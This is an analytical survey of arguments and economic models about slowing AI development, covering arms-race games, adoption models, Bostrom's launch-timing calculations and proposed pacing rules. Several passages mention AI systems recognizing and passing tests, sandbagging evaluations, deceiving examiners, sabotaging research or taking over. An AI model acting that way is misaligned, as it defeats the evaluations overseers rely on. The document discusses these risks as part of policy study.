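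Grace examines this with a game in which two players each decide whether to build weapons, at a cost of 1. A player who builds alone takes everything the other has, which is worth 10. In this arms race, each player does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then adds a 50 percent chance that everything both players have is destroyed if either or both of them build. If the other player holds back, building now gives an expected −1 and holding back gives 0. If the other player builds, building gives −6 and holding back gives −10. Each player therefore does best by making the same choice as the other.

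With her payoffs, both players build if the chance of destruction is below 45 percent, and neither builds if it is above 90 percent. Between those figures, each does what it expects the other to do. At 30 percent, neither player could sensibly leave the race. If a year of research raised both players' estimate to 60 percent, leaving would become sensible for both, provided each expected the other to leave, so the research would have created some of the willingness to act on its findings.

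Grace made these numbers up, and she points out that human extinction would be far worse than a loss of ten times the research costs of building powerful AI. If the loss from destruction were 100 instead of 10, players would start copying each other at about 8 percent.

In another of her models, players divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and each player's safety work also makes the other's system safer, but half as effectively. In one case, unaligned AI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom and the rival puts no effort into safety, yet a player still does best by putting all their effort into safety and giving up any chance of winning. She claims only that the models are better than the intuition that a rival's haste is always a reason to hurry, not that they are good.

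### Learning by waiting and learning by using

How information arrives is a separate problem, and economists who have modelled it for AI disagree. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, and the more capable it is by then, the more damage it does. Some sectors that have switched can't switch back. The paper's example is language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to withdraw even if they turn out to harm learning.

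Their key assumption is that people learn as time passes, however little they use the technology. If there is going to be a disaster, it arrives at random with a constant yearly rate λ. Every quiet year is therefore mildly good news, and the probability μ that the technology is disastrous falls at the rate

λμ(1 − μ).

In the numerical example, μ starts at 20 percent and λ is 5 percent a year, so a disaster, if one is coming, takes an average of 20 years to arrive. μ falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40.

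The best policy in this model is gradual adoption, starting in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and usually speeding up later. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption takes about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent, it takes almost 60. Adoption is slower for the better technology because it would do more damage if it went wrong, and because so much of its benefit lies in the distant future that a delay of some decades removes only a small part of the total.

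That last point makes the 60-year figure sensitive to the assumed growth rate. The example discounts the future at 4 percent a year, so a permanent loss that grows by 2.6 percent a year has a present value of about 71 times its first-year size. If the loss grows by 3.8 percent a year, the multiple is 500. Much of the extra delay comes from choosing a growth rate just below the discount rate. The direction of the result is more reliable than the number of years, and Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution.

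They also find that unregulated companies adopt the technology too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this with taxes, or by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low. In the model, the technology improves at the same rate however few sectors adopt it, so the results support slower deployment more directly than slower research or training.

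In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) models a case in which people can discover AI's harm only by using it. He calls the Acemoglu–Lensman process "lab learning", because somebody can discover the harm without anyone using the technology in the real world. His model has two periods. A planner decides how widely to adopt AI in the first, and if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second equals the share adopted.

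Let *b* be the benefit of full adoption, *d* the damage if AI is harmful, and δ the weight the planner gives to the second period. Without any learning, the planner should adopt AI only if the probability of harm is below *b*/*d*. If use reveals harm and the planner can reverse adoption, the limit rises to

(1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*).

(Gans's January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but his payoffs give a plus.) With a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and a weight of 0.9, the limit rises from 25 percent to about 39 percent. A planner who puts the chance of harm at 35 percent loses 0.4 on average in the first period. But the planner also has a 65 percent chance of learning that AI is safe and using it in the second period, and that chance has an expected value of 0.585.

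Irreversible adoption makes everybody more moderate. With the same numbers, a planner who sees a 20 percent chance of harm would adopt AI fully if nobody could learn anything, but now adopts it to 69 percent in the first period. A planner who sees a 26 percent chance would not have adopted it at all, but now goes to 47 percent for the sake of finding out. Gans summarizes how learning changes first-period adoption:

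| | People can reverse adoption | People can't reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Harm shows only through use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for a pessimist |
| Tests can find harm without use | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Here, "faster" and "slower" mean relative to a planner who can't learn anything. They don't indicate whether companies today are adopting AI too quickly or too slowly.

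Which assumption fits depends on the harm. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, mentions misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real deployment. Gans adds that a laboratory can find only direct effects. AI may make students harder to assess and so demotivate them, but over the longer term it gives them new and more personal ways to learn. A test lasting a few weeks could easily detect the first effect and miss the second.

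The argument for learning through use is much weaker for the dangers that worry Amodei. Developers can test whether a model will help somebody build a weapon or will attack another company's computers, and nobody should want to find this out by releasing it to customers. Gans also assumes that the planner always reaches the second period, but if a disaster killed everyone in the first, nobody would be left to use what was learned.

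The economists differ less in their policy suggestions than in their models. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends more small-scale experiments, instead of a pause, to find harms while people can still limit the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that early adoption may help people learn, and that this might justify trying the technology in a few sectors. I think a cautious regulator could accept both suggestions, since a small experiment is also a form of slow adoption.

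Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a company that learns about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting, and that can't scale back down. The two kinds of learning can depend on each other. For example, some side effects appear only after a technology has been widely used for long enough, so a trial that is too short or too small would miss them.

They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale the technology in each period and changes as new information arrives. The regulator sets the cap by working out the path it would choose for society if it controlled the technology itself. The company may know more than the regulator. It may also gain more than society from success, or lose less from failure, so it tends to want to go faster. If it stays below the cap anyway, it has seen some reason to be careful, and they prove that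 this restraint never leaves society worse off on average than the regulator's own path. The regulator therefore doesn't need to know what the company knows or exactly what it wants. No other policy has a better worst case. Among policies with this guarantee, the adaptive limit is the only one the regulator would still have reason to follow later, provided one further technical condition holds.

The result supports a cap but doesn't determine how low it should be. If people learned little by waiting and a lot by using the technology, the cap could rise quickly. Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider the case where people can make a bad technology good by developing safety methods or passing laws, but this is harder once the technology is widespread. Waiting then gives people time to fix the technology as well as learn about it. The regulator must still be able to see how far a company has scaled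 its technology and stop the company at the cap, which is more realistic for deployment than for research.

### Does care pick a better path?

Even if people learn something during a delay and act on it, the delay will lead to a much better future only if early choices matter for a long time. Economists call a process path-dependent if early events, even small or accidental ones, influence where it ends up. Grace (2024) argues that the first AI systems shape the ones that follow, which is a claim about path dependence.

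The economist Paul David made the QWERTY keyboard the standard example in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). The designers of an early typewriter arranged the letters partly to stop the type bars from jamming, and the layout stayed in use after jamming was no longer a problem. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had those machines, and offices bought them because typists knew the layout. August Dvorak and a colleague designed a rival keyboard in the 1930s. According to David, US Navy experiments found that the extra speed would pay for a typist's retraining within ten days of full-time work, yet hardly anyone switched.

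Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy's experiments badly designed, and suspected that Dvorak, who was serving in the Navy, had been involved in them. They preferred Earle Strong's 1956 study for the US government, in which ten typists retrained on the Dvorak keyboard. The typists needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to get back to their old speed. After that they improved more slowly than a group who had extra training on QWERTY. If Dvorak isn't much better than QWERTY, people who stay with QWERTY aren't making a mistake.

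I think Liebowitz and Margolis have the stronger case about the keyboards, but it doesn't refute David's mechanism. The layout persisted long after its original purpose had gone. That is evidence that early choices can last, but not that this one was bad or that more care would have led to a better one.

It's also hard to see how a delay would have helped. Touch typing developed because people were using the machines, and it became common only in the late 1880s, more than a decade after QWERTY typewriters went on sale. If the manufacturer had held its typewriter back for ten years, its designers would still not have known how fast ten trained fingers could move on each layout. This was the kind of learning from use that Gans describes, and it came after the irreversible choice of layout.

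Gans cites research by the economist Bryan on nuclear power. It found that military criteria drove early choices and that later designs followed them, at the expense of options that might have been safer and more efficient. More time might not have changed this, because the people choosing knew what they wanted and weren't trying to build the safest civilian power station. Greater care would have led to better designs only if someone had been considering civilian needs.

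He sees a similar danger in AI. Markets reward the leading approach, and scientists compete to beat established benchmarks, so most of the effort goes into a few architectures (basic designs for AI systems). By the time people discover that one of them is harmful, it may have advanced so far that switching is no longer practical. He proposes funding alternatives early. A government could do this without slowing AI development, though the alternatives would have a better chance of catching up if the leading approach were advancing more slowly.

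A pause could even strengthen the lock-in. If companies stopped training new models but kept selling the existing ones, customers would build their businesses around those models and students would train to work with them. Keeping other paths open requires somebody to work on alternatives, or at least to limit dependence on the current design.

Another objection is that people disagree about which future is best. One person hopes AI will do nearly all the work, and another thinks that would be a disaster. With an extra five years, they might correct their mistakes about what AI can do, but they might not come any closer to wanting the same future. In the worked example, everybody agreed that +100 was good and −300 was bad. If half of them reversed the signs, they would still learn which case they were in by waiting, but they would disagree about what to do.

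Grace has had a version of this dispute with friends who favour racing. She asks them whether foreign values would really be worse than local ones, since any humans with vast intelligence available to them could probably create a good future. Her friends answer that a foolish winner might lock in a badly thought-out version of its values before that happened. This worry is a reason for the United States to win, but also a reason for nobody, including the United States, to lock in anything quickly.

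Almost no one wants human extinction or a permanent dictatorship, even among people who disagree about which future is best. A delay that made these outcomes less likely would therefore be an improvement for supporters of almost any future. The case for delay is weaker when the aim is to choose among several good futures, because the value of the delay then depends on who will make the choice when it ends. People who expect to lose influence in the meantime have a reason to prefer choosing now.

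## The view that delay pays at the right moment and under the right conditions

A year of delay may achieve very little at one stage of AI development and a great deal at another. People who believe this ask when a delay would come, how much safer AI systems would become during it, and what would keep a company from using the time for something else, rather than supporting or opposing slowdowns in general. Bostrom's working paper is the fullest attempt to answer the first two questions. He lists ways a pause can backfire in about two pages and spends most of the rest working out how long people should wait before launching superintelligence.

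### A risky operation

Bostrom compares the launch to surgery for severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient runs a small risk of dying each day, and that risk accumulates. The patient may die during surgery, but otherwise gains many years of better health. Surgeons may be more skilled next year, which is a reason to wait, but the patient may die before then.

The patient in this comparison stands for everyone now alive. Philosophers call this standpoint person-affecting because it counts the interests of existing people but not those of future generations, who may never be born. The comparison also leaves out considerations described as arcane, such as whether digital minds matter morally.

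He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, which means a yearly death rate of 1/40, or 2.5 percent. After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, and the death rate falls to 1/1,400 a year, so people live another 1,400 years on average. A failed launch kills everyone immediately.

If people had to choose between launching today and never launching, a launch would raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of failure was below about 97 percent, because a 3 percent chance of living 1,400 more years adds up to an expected 42 years. If people lived only 60 years after a launch, the limit would be 33 percent. Bostrom denies that a 97 percent risk is therefore acceptable, because the calculation covers only life expectancy.

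People can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Let *p* be the risk that a launch fails, and let *r* be the rate at which safety work reduces it, so that a risk of *p*₀ today becomes *p*₀*e*^(−*rt*) after *t* years. Let *m*₀ and *m*₁ be the death rates before and after a successful launch. A little more waiting is worthwhile as long as

*rp* + *m*₁ > *m*₀(1 − *p*).

The term *rp* is the yearly fall in the risk. The small term *m*₁ counts the extra year that people live before the launch, which is one year out of 1,400. The right-hand side is the chance that somebody dies during the year and misses a launch that would have worked. If the risk is 50 percent and *r* is 0.10, a year's wait removes about 5 percentage points of risk, while the chance of missing a successful launch is only 1.25 percent. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it, and there is more to miss.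 The two sides become equal, and launching is best, when the risk reaches

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

If the risk is already below this level, people should launch at once. The next table gives new calculations from the formula, not figures from the paper. They all assume a starting risk of 50 percent, at which an immediate launch would give a life expectancy of 700 years.

| Rate *r* | Risk at which launching is best | Best wait | Life expectancy with the best wait |
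|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 54% | None | 700 years |
| 0.05 | 32% | 8.7 years | 770 years |
| 0.10 | 19% | 9.5 years | 900 years |
| 1 | 2.4% | 3.0 years | 1,270 years |

These agree with the appendix and the main results of the paper. Bostrom uses yearly percentage cuts, and a 10 percent cut corresponds to a continuous rate of 0.105, for which he gives a wait of 9.4 years. (A reader found one misprint in his results. With a starting risk of 95 percent and a yearly cut of 1 percent, the wait should be 31.4 years and not 14.3.)

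The wait is longest, about 9.6 years, when safety progresses at a rate of about 0.08. It is shorter when progress is slow or very fast. At a rate of 0.02, a year of work removes about 1 percentage point of risk, which is less than the chance of dying before a launch that would have succeeded. At a rate of 1, waiting is very valuable at first, but the risk falls so quickly that little is left to remove after three years.

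Nobody knows the rate in advance, but waiting too long loses less than launching too early. If people wait 9.5 years because they expect a rate of 0.10, and it proves to be 0.02, their life expectancy is about 656 years instead of 700, a loss of 6 percent. If they launch at once because they expect 0.02, and the rate would have been 0.10, their life expectancy is 700 years instead of 900, a loss of 22 percent. Someone unsure of the rate should therefore lean towards waiting, especially since they can stop waiting if the safety work goes badly.

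The recommended delay gets shorter when people repeat the calculation later, because the risk has fallen by then. A planner who starts with a wait of 9.5 years and recalculates a year later gets 8.5. This addresses one reader's suspicion that the calculation would recommend the same delay every year, so that nobody ever launched.

### What people want from the extra years

The basic model treats a 1,400-year life as 35 times as good as a 40-year life, which few people believe. Bostrom changes this and other assumptions in later versions. The table shows how much these changes affect his results for a starting risk of 50 percent. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

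| Assumption | Wait if risk falls 10% a year | Wait if risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 9.4 years | None |
| People discount future years at 3% a year | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life after the launch is twice as good | 6.7 years | None |
| People value extra years less the more they have | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting has such a strong effect because it reduces the value of a much longer life. At 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only 1.8 times as much as one of 40. Making life after the launch twice as good restores much of the difference.

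When safety work is fairly quick, the model's recommended delay is between about 7 and 11 years under all four sets of assumptions. When it is slow, the recommendation ranges from no delay to 29 years, depending on how much people care about the distant future. The model therefore gives much less guidance to people who expect slow progress on safety, though they probably need it most.

Even at the best time to launch, the risk is still large. It is 20.6 percent with all the changes in the table and a risk that falls by 10 percent a year. Halving it would take another seven years at the same rate, and about a sixth of the people alive at the launch date would have died by then.

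### When safety work goes fastest

The analysis so far has assumed that risk falls at a constant rate, but Bostrom expects the rate to depend on what researchers have available to study. In his first phase the dangerous system doesn't exist yet, so they work on weaker systems and on theory. The second phase begins when developers could launch that system. Researchers can then test it under controlled conditions, raise its capabilities slowly, and use it to help with the safety work. He expects progress to be very rapid for some weeks or months and fairly rapid for about a year, with diminishing returns after that as they run out of easier problems.

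In one of his scenarios, the system already exists and the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70 percent for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent for the following year, 5 percent for the next five years, and 2 percent after that. A risk of 50 percent would then fall to about 35 percent after 3.6 months, 26 percent after 1.3 years, and 20 percent after 6.3 years. The best pause in this scenario is 1.3 years. At the 5 percent rate he assumes for the first phase of some other scenarios, reducing the risk from 50 to 26 percent would take almost 13 years.

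This is a strong argument for saving a pause until late, if he is right about the burst of progress. The figure of 1.3 years recurs in his results because he assumes the burst will end then. If it lasted three years, the best pause from the same starting point would also be about three years.

Bostrom also considers a case where people can choose how fast to build the system. Suppose it would normally take ten years, the risk starts at 50 percent, and safety work cuts that risk by 5 percent a year. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to build the system as fast as possible and then spend 1.3 years making it safer. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." One reader compared it to accelerating towards a cliff and pulling the handbrake at the last moment.

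By the same figures, the launch would come 10 years earlier than if people built the system at normal speed and then paused for 1.3 years, but the risk at launch would be 26 percent instead of 16 percent. A sick or elderly person might accept that trade. The result also assumes that the burst of progress would be just as productive after a rushed approach, although a company that had hurried might have fewer people and tools ready to use it.

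A more serious difficulty is that, in this model, AI can cause a catastrophe only at launch. The system is harmless while researchers study it, so the second phase is an ideal time to learn. But the Hugging Face attack happened during a test. If a system could do irreversible damage while its developers were studying it, the pause would have to start earlier, before they ran it at full capability. Bostrom comes closest to this worry when he considers a world that becomes more dangerous once such systems exist. He represents the danger as a doubled death rate, which shortens the best pause because people who are dying faster gain more from a quick launch. A danger that came from running the system would instead be a reason to stop running it.

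### Letting the results decide

In the next version, nobody knows how dangerous the new system is. The risk at the start of the second phase is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Each time safety work has cut the risk by a further fifth, researchers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A system usually fails at 80 percent risk and passes at 20 percent, so the tests mostly separate terrible systems from those that are not obviously terrible.

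The first test comes about ten weeks into the second phase, when the average risk across the seven possibilities has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. A rational observer lowers their estimate to about 24 percent if the system passes and raises it to about 64 percent if it fails (both figures are calculated from Bostrom's assumptions). The observer then decides whether to launch or keep working until the next test.

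A policy that bases the delay on test results does at least as well as any fixed delay, since people can always ignore the results. It also adjusts the wait to the danger. In the scenario where the system already exists and safety progress eventually slows to 5 and then 2 percent a year, the average wait is 1.4 years if the initial risk was 1 percent and 8.9 years if it was 99 percent. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and reduces the risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another scenario, testing moves the average launch from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk at launch.

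The improvement in overall value is small, between 0.06 and 3.58 percent across Bostrom's eight scenarios. He attributes this to the weak and infrequent tests he assumed, and adds that real tests could also guide the safety work. He acknowledges that the test results are valuable only if someone is willing to act on them, as with any delay justified by option value. His model does not include the pressure a company faces when customers are waiting and a rival is a month behind.

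The model also doesn't include systems that try to pass the tests. In the model, more dangerous systems fail more often. If the most dangerous system were also the best at recognizing a test, a run of passes would be weak evidence of safety and might even be a sign of danger.

### Whose lives count

Most critics of the paper on the forum LessWrong objected to its person-affecting standpoint. They argued that people alive today care about their children's lives and about whether humanity continues, so even a policy that serves only existing people shouldn't ignore the future. Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider the standpoint the whole truth but thinks it belongs in a more complete view. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future ones.

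People who care less about future generations may still care whether humanity survives, and anyone who cares about that even a little has good reason to wait longer. One reader calculated how much longer, using the basic model but assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make the future safer. Every wait in the main results grew by at least four years. For example, if the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, people who consider only themselves would wait 8 months and could expect to live 1,120 years. If they accepted a life expectancy of about 1,000 years, they would wait 11 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 percent to 6 percent.

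A related objection is that the basic model treats a one-in-five chance that everybody dies as equal to the certain death of one person in five, because the expected number of years lost is the same. But if one person in five died, the survivors could have children and carry on what people value, which would be impossible if everybody died. Bostrom left the analysis of risks to humanity as a whole for possible future work, and without it the paper isn't enough to determine when superintelligence should arrive.

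The model also treats death as the worst possible outcome, which leaves out worse ones a reader might worry about, such as inescapable servitude under whoever controls the AI. If a failed launch were as bad as a successful one is good, then with a starting risk of 50 percent and a rate of 0.10, the best wait would rise from 9.5 to 16.4 years.

Readers also called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary. Even in the basic model, a larger figure would not always favour an immediate launch, contrary to what they suspected. If people never died after a successful launch, the wait at a rate of 0.10 would still be 9.2 years, because the prospect of living forever gives them a strong reason to make sure the launch succeeds. A smaller figure changes the wait more. With 60 years instead of 1,400, the wait would be 20 years.

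The benefits may not reach everyone. If only one person in ten got the long life and the rest still had 40 years, the wait that is best for the average would grow only to 11.7 years, but nine people in ten would face the risk of the launch and gain nothing. People also differ in how long they can wait. At a rate of 0.10, somebody with 10 years left would want to launch within a month, while somebody with 60 years left would wait 13 years. Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to people who are badly off now would favour an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

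Several readers complained that Bostrom had neglected other ways to live longer, such as medical research on ageing, or preserving people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them. He agreed that progress in either would justify a longer wait for AI. But he expects preservation to stay unpopular and research on ageing to stay slow, unless AI short of superintelligence speeds it up. In his scenario where the system already exists, if the ordinary death rate falls to 1/1,400 before the launch and he discounts the future at 1.5 percent a year, the best pause for a starting risk of 50 percent is 14.9 years instead of 1.3.

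### Surgical and regulatory pauses

Bostrom assumes that safety work continues at a known rate during a delay. Other writers have tried to design a delay that would make this happen. Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) sorted the proposals from that year's online debate about pausing AI. The simplest was the six-month pause in the 2023 open letter. Many participants had signed the letter, but the debate's organizers couldn't find anybody to defend the pause. Most people expected the companies to need six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, and nobody had planned what to do with the time.

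As Alexander describes it, a surgical pause would come just before developers could build dangerous AI, when researchers would have the most advanced safe models to study. It would last slightly less time than the lead over the nearest irresponsible rival, so just under two years if China were two years behind. A leading laboratory could pause alone, but it could pause for longer if its competitors or the government cooperated.

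The timing of a surgical pause makes safety work more productive, but the pause doesn't force anyone to do that work. The plan also depends on how close dangerous AI is and how far behind rivals are, and people may not know either. Supporters suggest being very cautious about both, by stopping earlier and resuming sooner than the ideal plan would require. Alexander also questioned how urgently researchers needed better models. The handful he asked in 2023 said GPT-4 still kept them fully occupied.

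A regulatory pause lasts until society has finished its preparations. David Manheim, a participant in the debate, wanted an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration. It would quickly approve small systems and new uses of existing ones, but examine each new frontier model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking computers or spreading copies of itself. Development could resume once the agency existed. This design makes the extra time more likely to lead to careful decisions, because companies can't shorten the pause by ignoring the problem, and each later frontier model has to pass a review.

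The obvious risk is too much caution. According to Alexander, regulation usually prevents the harm it targets, but it also prevents a lot of good. Medicines in the United States are mostly safe and fairly effective, but approval is so expensive that few new ones appear, and he believes hundreds of thousands of people have died because of the delays. Someone who fears that AI could destroy the world may accept an agency that regulates AI this strictly, but someone who mainly fears spam won't.

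The agency could also fail in the opposite direction. A sufficiently capable system might deceive its examiners, or do damage from inside the test environment before anyone approved it. The second possibility seems less speculative now, after the Hugging Face attack, than it did in 2023.

Alexander was willing to consider either pause, and a stronger one if other countries joined. He put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20 percent. But he also thought there was a more than 50 percent chance that, without AI, people would be dead or in steep decline within a century. This is one reason he prefers short, carefully designed pauses. A 50 percent chance over a century is about 0.7 percent a year. If AI has an 80 percent chance of going well, a year of delay is worthwhile if it raises that chance by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Even someone as pessimistic as he is about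 a world without AI should therefore accept a long pause, provided safety work keeps making progress.

Holly Elmore, who was organizing protests in favour of a pause, thought he had relied too much on opponents of a pause when distinguishing between pauses. She told him that most campaigners wanted a long pause in which researchers might solve alignment or governments might write effective rules. If alignment proved impossible, she argued, people would at least stay alive while the pause lasted. Her version is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on anyone using the time well, but that also makes the pause much harder to end.

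### Four ways to pace American companies

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) appeared a week after the employees' letter and describes rules the US government could impose. The group spent less than a week on the rules and presents them as tentative. It recommends starting with the easiest rules and moving to better but harder ones.

The easiest option is a temporary pause in improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could require companies to use all their computing power to run finished models for outside customers. Companies would keep earning money but couldn't train anything new.

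This option does not ensure that the extra time leads to more careful decisions. Its strictest form would even prevent safety experiments that need a company's own computers, because all of those computers would be serving customers. The AI Futures Project would like to reserve some computing power for safety research, but expects companies and regulators to struggle to distinguish it from capabilities research. Companies might also generate training data before the pause and use it afterwards, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. The group regards this option as a stopgap until the government can enforce something better.

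The second option sets minimum shares of computing power for particular uses. A company might have to use at least 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for improving capabilities. This would make a differential slowdown a legal requirement. To stop companies from labelling capabilities work as safety work, the government would make them publish the code and results of their safety research. A company that mislabelled its work would then pay for all the research and share the benefits with every competitor.

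Publication is a clever solution because an auditor only has to check that the work is public, not what it is for. But companies don't want to reveal how their best models work, so they might run the safety experiments on less relevant ones. The AI Futures Project would allow some exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let outside auditors approve others. It would start by reserving about 5 percent of computing power for safety, low enough to do little harm even if companies used it all for capabilities, and raise the share once the rules worked. Even then, it assumes in its projections that the published safety work would advance capabilities as much as using another 5 percent of the computing power for capabilities would.

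A company could also cheat by paying an outside customer to produce training data and send it back, so the group would ban companies from buying such data or training on their customers' use of the models. If the government adjusted the shares according to how capable the models were, a company might train its models to do badly on the tests. The group thinks auditors could probably detect this.

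A minimum share guarantees effort on safety research, but being careful also means acting on the results. A company could spend exactly 25 percent on safety research, publish a worrying result, and carry on training with the 5 percent. The fixed shares also add most of the extra time too early, while models are still relatively weak. The AI Futures Project wants most of it to come late, when the danger is greatest and AI systems can help with alignment.

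The third option, an alternative to the second, would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The government would enforce this wait, which is about twenty times as long as the one Anthropic promised in the autumn. The public would probably get each model before its developer used it to build the next one, so outsiders would have time to find its faults. The rule would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its aims. The rule's effect grows with the speed of automated research, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object to it.

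But the nine months only create an opportunity to find problems, and nobody has to look for them unless the government adds a minimum share for safety research. Auditors would also have to decide which uses of a model count as help with AI research. Exemptions for testing and safety would make the rule more useful but easier to evade, and the group would drop them if they caused too much trouble.

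The fourth option limits risk itself. Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would require the company to keep that risk below a maximum. The company would have to support its plans with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that they are safe enough. This links speed to care more directly than any of the other proposals, because the company could go faster when its case was strong and would have to slow down or withdraw a model when it was weak. A company might choose a method ten times less efficient because it was safer, or give a named person the power to shut down a model that misbehaved.

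As an example, the AI Futures Project supposes that at full speed it would take 18 months to get from AI that fully automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts at almost all intellectual work. It puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that period at 75 percent, and imagines reducing this to 40 percent while staying ahead of China. With three leading companies, it calculates a limit on takeover risk of about 1 percent a month for each. The group calls this limit enormously high and compares it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

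A fixed monthly limit on risk works only for a short transition. If all three companies used their full allowance, the total risk would reach 40 percent after 17 months and 60 percent after 30. The limit would therefore have to become stricter the longer the slowdown lasted, or the extra time would give the companies more months in which to take risks.

The group acknowledges other problems. The rule needs competent assessors to put numbers on a risk that nobody has measured, and existing outside assessments of AI companies contain no such numbers. Companies would press the assessors for favourable estimates. A hostile government could use the assessors' judgments to punish a company it disliked, and bias in those judgments would be hard to prove. Computing shares are much easier to check than risk estimates. The limit might also encourage companies to keep this month's risk low while neglecting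 research that takes years.

The authors agree that aggressive pacing should start by the time companies would rather fire all their human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Their median forecasts for this point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether aggressive pacing should start now. They all support immediate, moderate trials, especially of a safety share of 5 to 20 percent, so that auditors and officials can learn how to enforce the rules before much depends on them. These trials would also address the main weakness of a surgical pause, which is that institutions must be ready at a moment nobody can predict.

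### A verified international slowdown

American rules can provide only limited extra time if China doesn't slow down as well. The AI Futures Project estimates the US lead at about four to eight months. It thinks China would need longer, roughly a year, to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn partly from American models and algorithms. If Chinese dominance became imminent, the United States could speed up again. The group also thinks a slowdown could lengthen the lead by giving American companies time to improve security. They can't yet protect their models against theft by a government, so racing ahead may give China the same models shortly afterwards.

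"AI 2040: Plan A", an earlier proposal written as a scenario, describes the United States and China jointly controlling the pace of AI development under rules that each can verify the other is following. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, claims that such an agreement could create years and potentially decades of additional time, compared with at most a year or so from American rules alone. Governments would then have time to set up the more difficult systems, including limits based on safety cases, and correct them when they failed. No such agreement exists, so the claim rests on the group's judgment of what countries could accept and enforce.

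In the scenario, all AI research becomes public. That makes cheating easier to detect, lets more people contribute to safety, and gives companies less reason to pay for advances that their rivals will get for free. Engineers also modify data centres to run models but not train them, which requires preparation. If the two governments wanted to stop quickly before suitable equipment was ready, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips.

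A long agreement would also build up a capability overhang, which would be dangerous if the agreement collapsed. The scenario's remedy is "mutually assured compute destruction", which would leave neither side with the hardware to exploit a collapse. The group considers this much less important for American rules, which would probably end sooner and leave less unused computing power. Governments would also have to find data centres outside the agreement, because neither country is likely to trust the other's claim that it has none.

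Alexander pointed out in 2023 that the difficulty of reaching an international agreement shouldn't stop governments from starting to negotiate one. A government can negotiate first and sign only if enough others do, so it doesn't have to slow its own companies while it finds out whether China would agree.

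## Does extra time produce better safety research?

A delay helps safety researchers only if they are short of time. They may instead be short of colleagues, computing power, or models advanced enough to be worth studying. A laboratory that lacks only people can hire more without slowing development, and one that is waiting for a better model would wait longer if everybody paused.

### Work that people can't share out

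Work is serial when each step needs the result of the one before, and parallel when people can do the steps at the same time. Suppose a serial safety project has four steps of three months each. If a dangerous model is six months away, the team will finish only two steps, however many people join it, and would need another six months to finish the rest. If the steps were parallel, four teams could finish them all in three months, and nobody would need the delay.

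Nate Soares applied this distinction to AI in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). He was answering researchers who admit that their work advances capabilities but think it advances alignment more. In his simplified model, aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people in all areas, takes 1,000 person-years. People can do 900 of them in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 are four pieces that each take 25 years, whoever works on them. If AGI is 26 years away, there is just enough time to finish. A discovery that brings AGI two years closer is then fatal, even if it also completes all 900 years of parallel work, because the 25-year pieces can't be finished in time.

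In this model, forty people could finish all the work in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the rest. Adding more people wouldn't speed it up, so beyond forty only extra time helps. But the model supports short pauses less than it seems to, because their value depends on when AGI would arrive. One extra year is enough to finish the work if AGI is 24 years away, but if it is ten years away, even ten extra years leave all four long pieces unfinished.

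Soares expects theory to be the most serial part of the research, because researchers need the right concepts before they can use them. In the worst case, a field has to wait for a new generation that grew up with a half-finished theory, as he thinks happened in quantum physics. He considers observing how existing models behave much more parallel, since many people can do it at once.

He also suspects that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that four times as many people wouldn't finish in a quarter of the time, because each new person with a strong vision pushes in a new direction. One reader replied that a larger field still helps if a few directions are worth vastly more than the rest, because it is more likely to include one of them. Under a Pareto distribution, a standard model of such inequality, quadrupling the number of attempts roughly doubles the expected value of the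 best one if the tail index is 2, and multiplies it by about 3.5 if the index is 1.1. The reader conceded that each attempt may still need a minimum amount of time.

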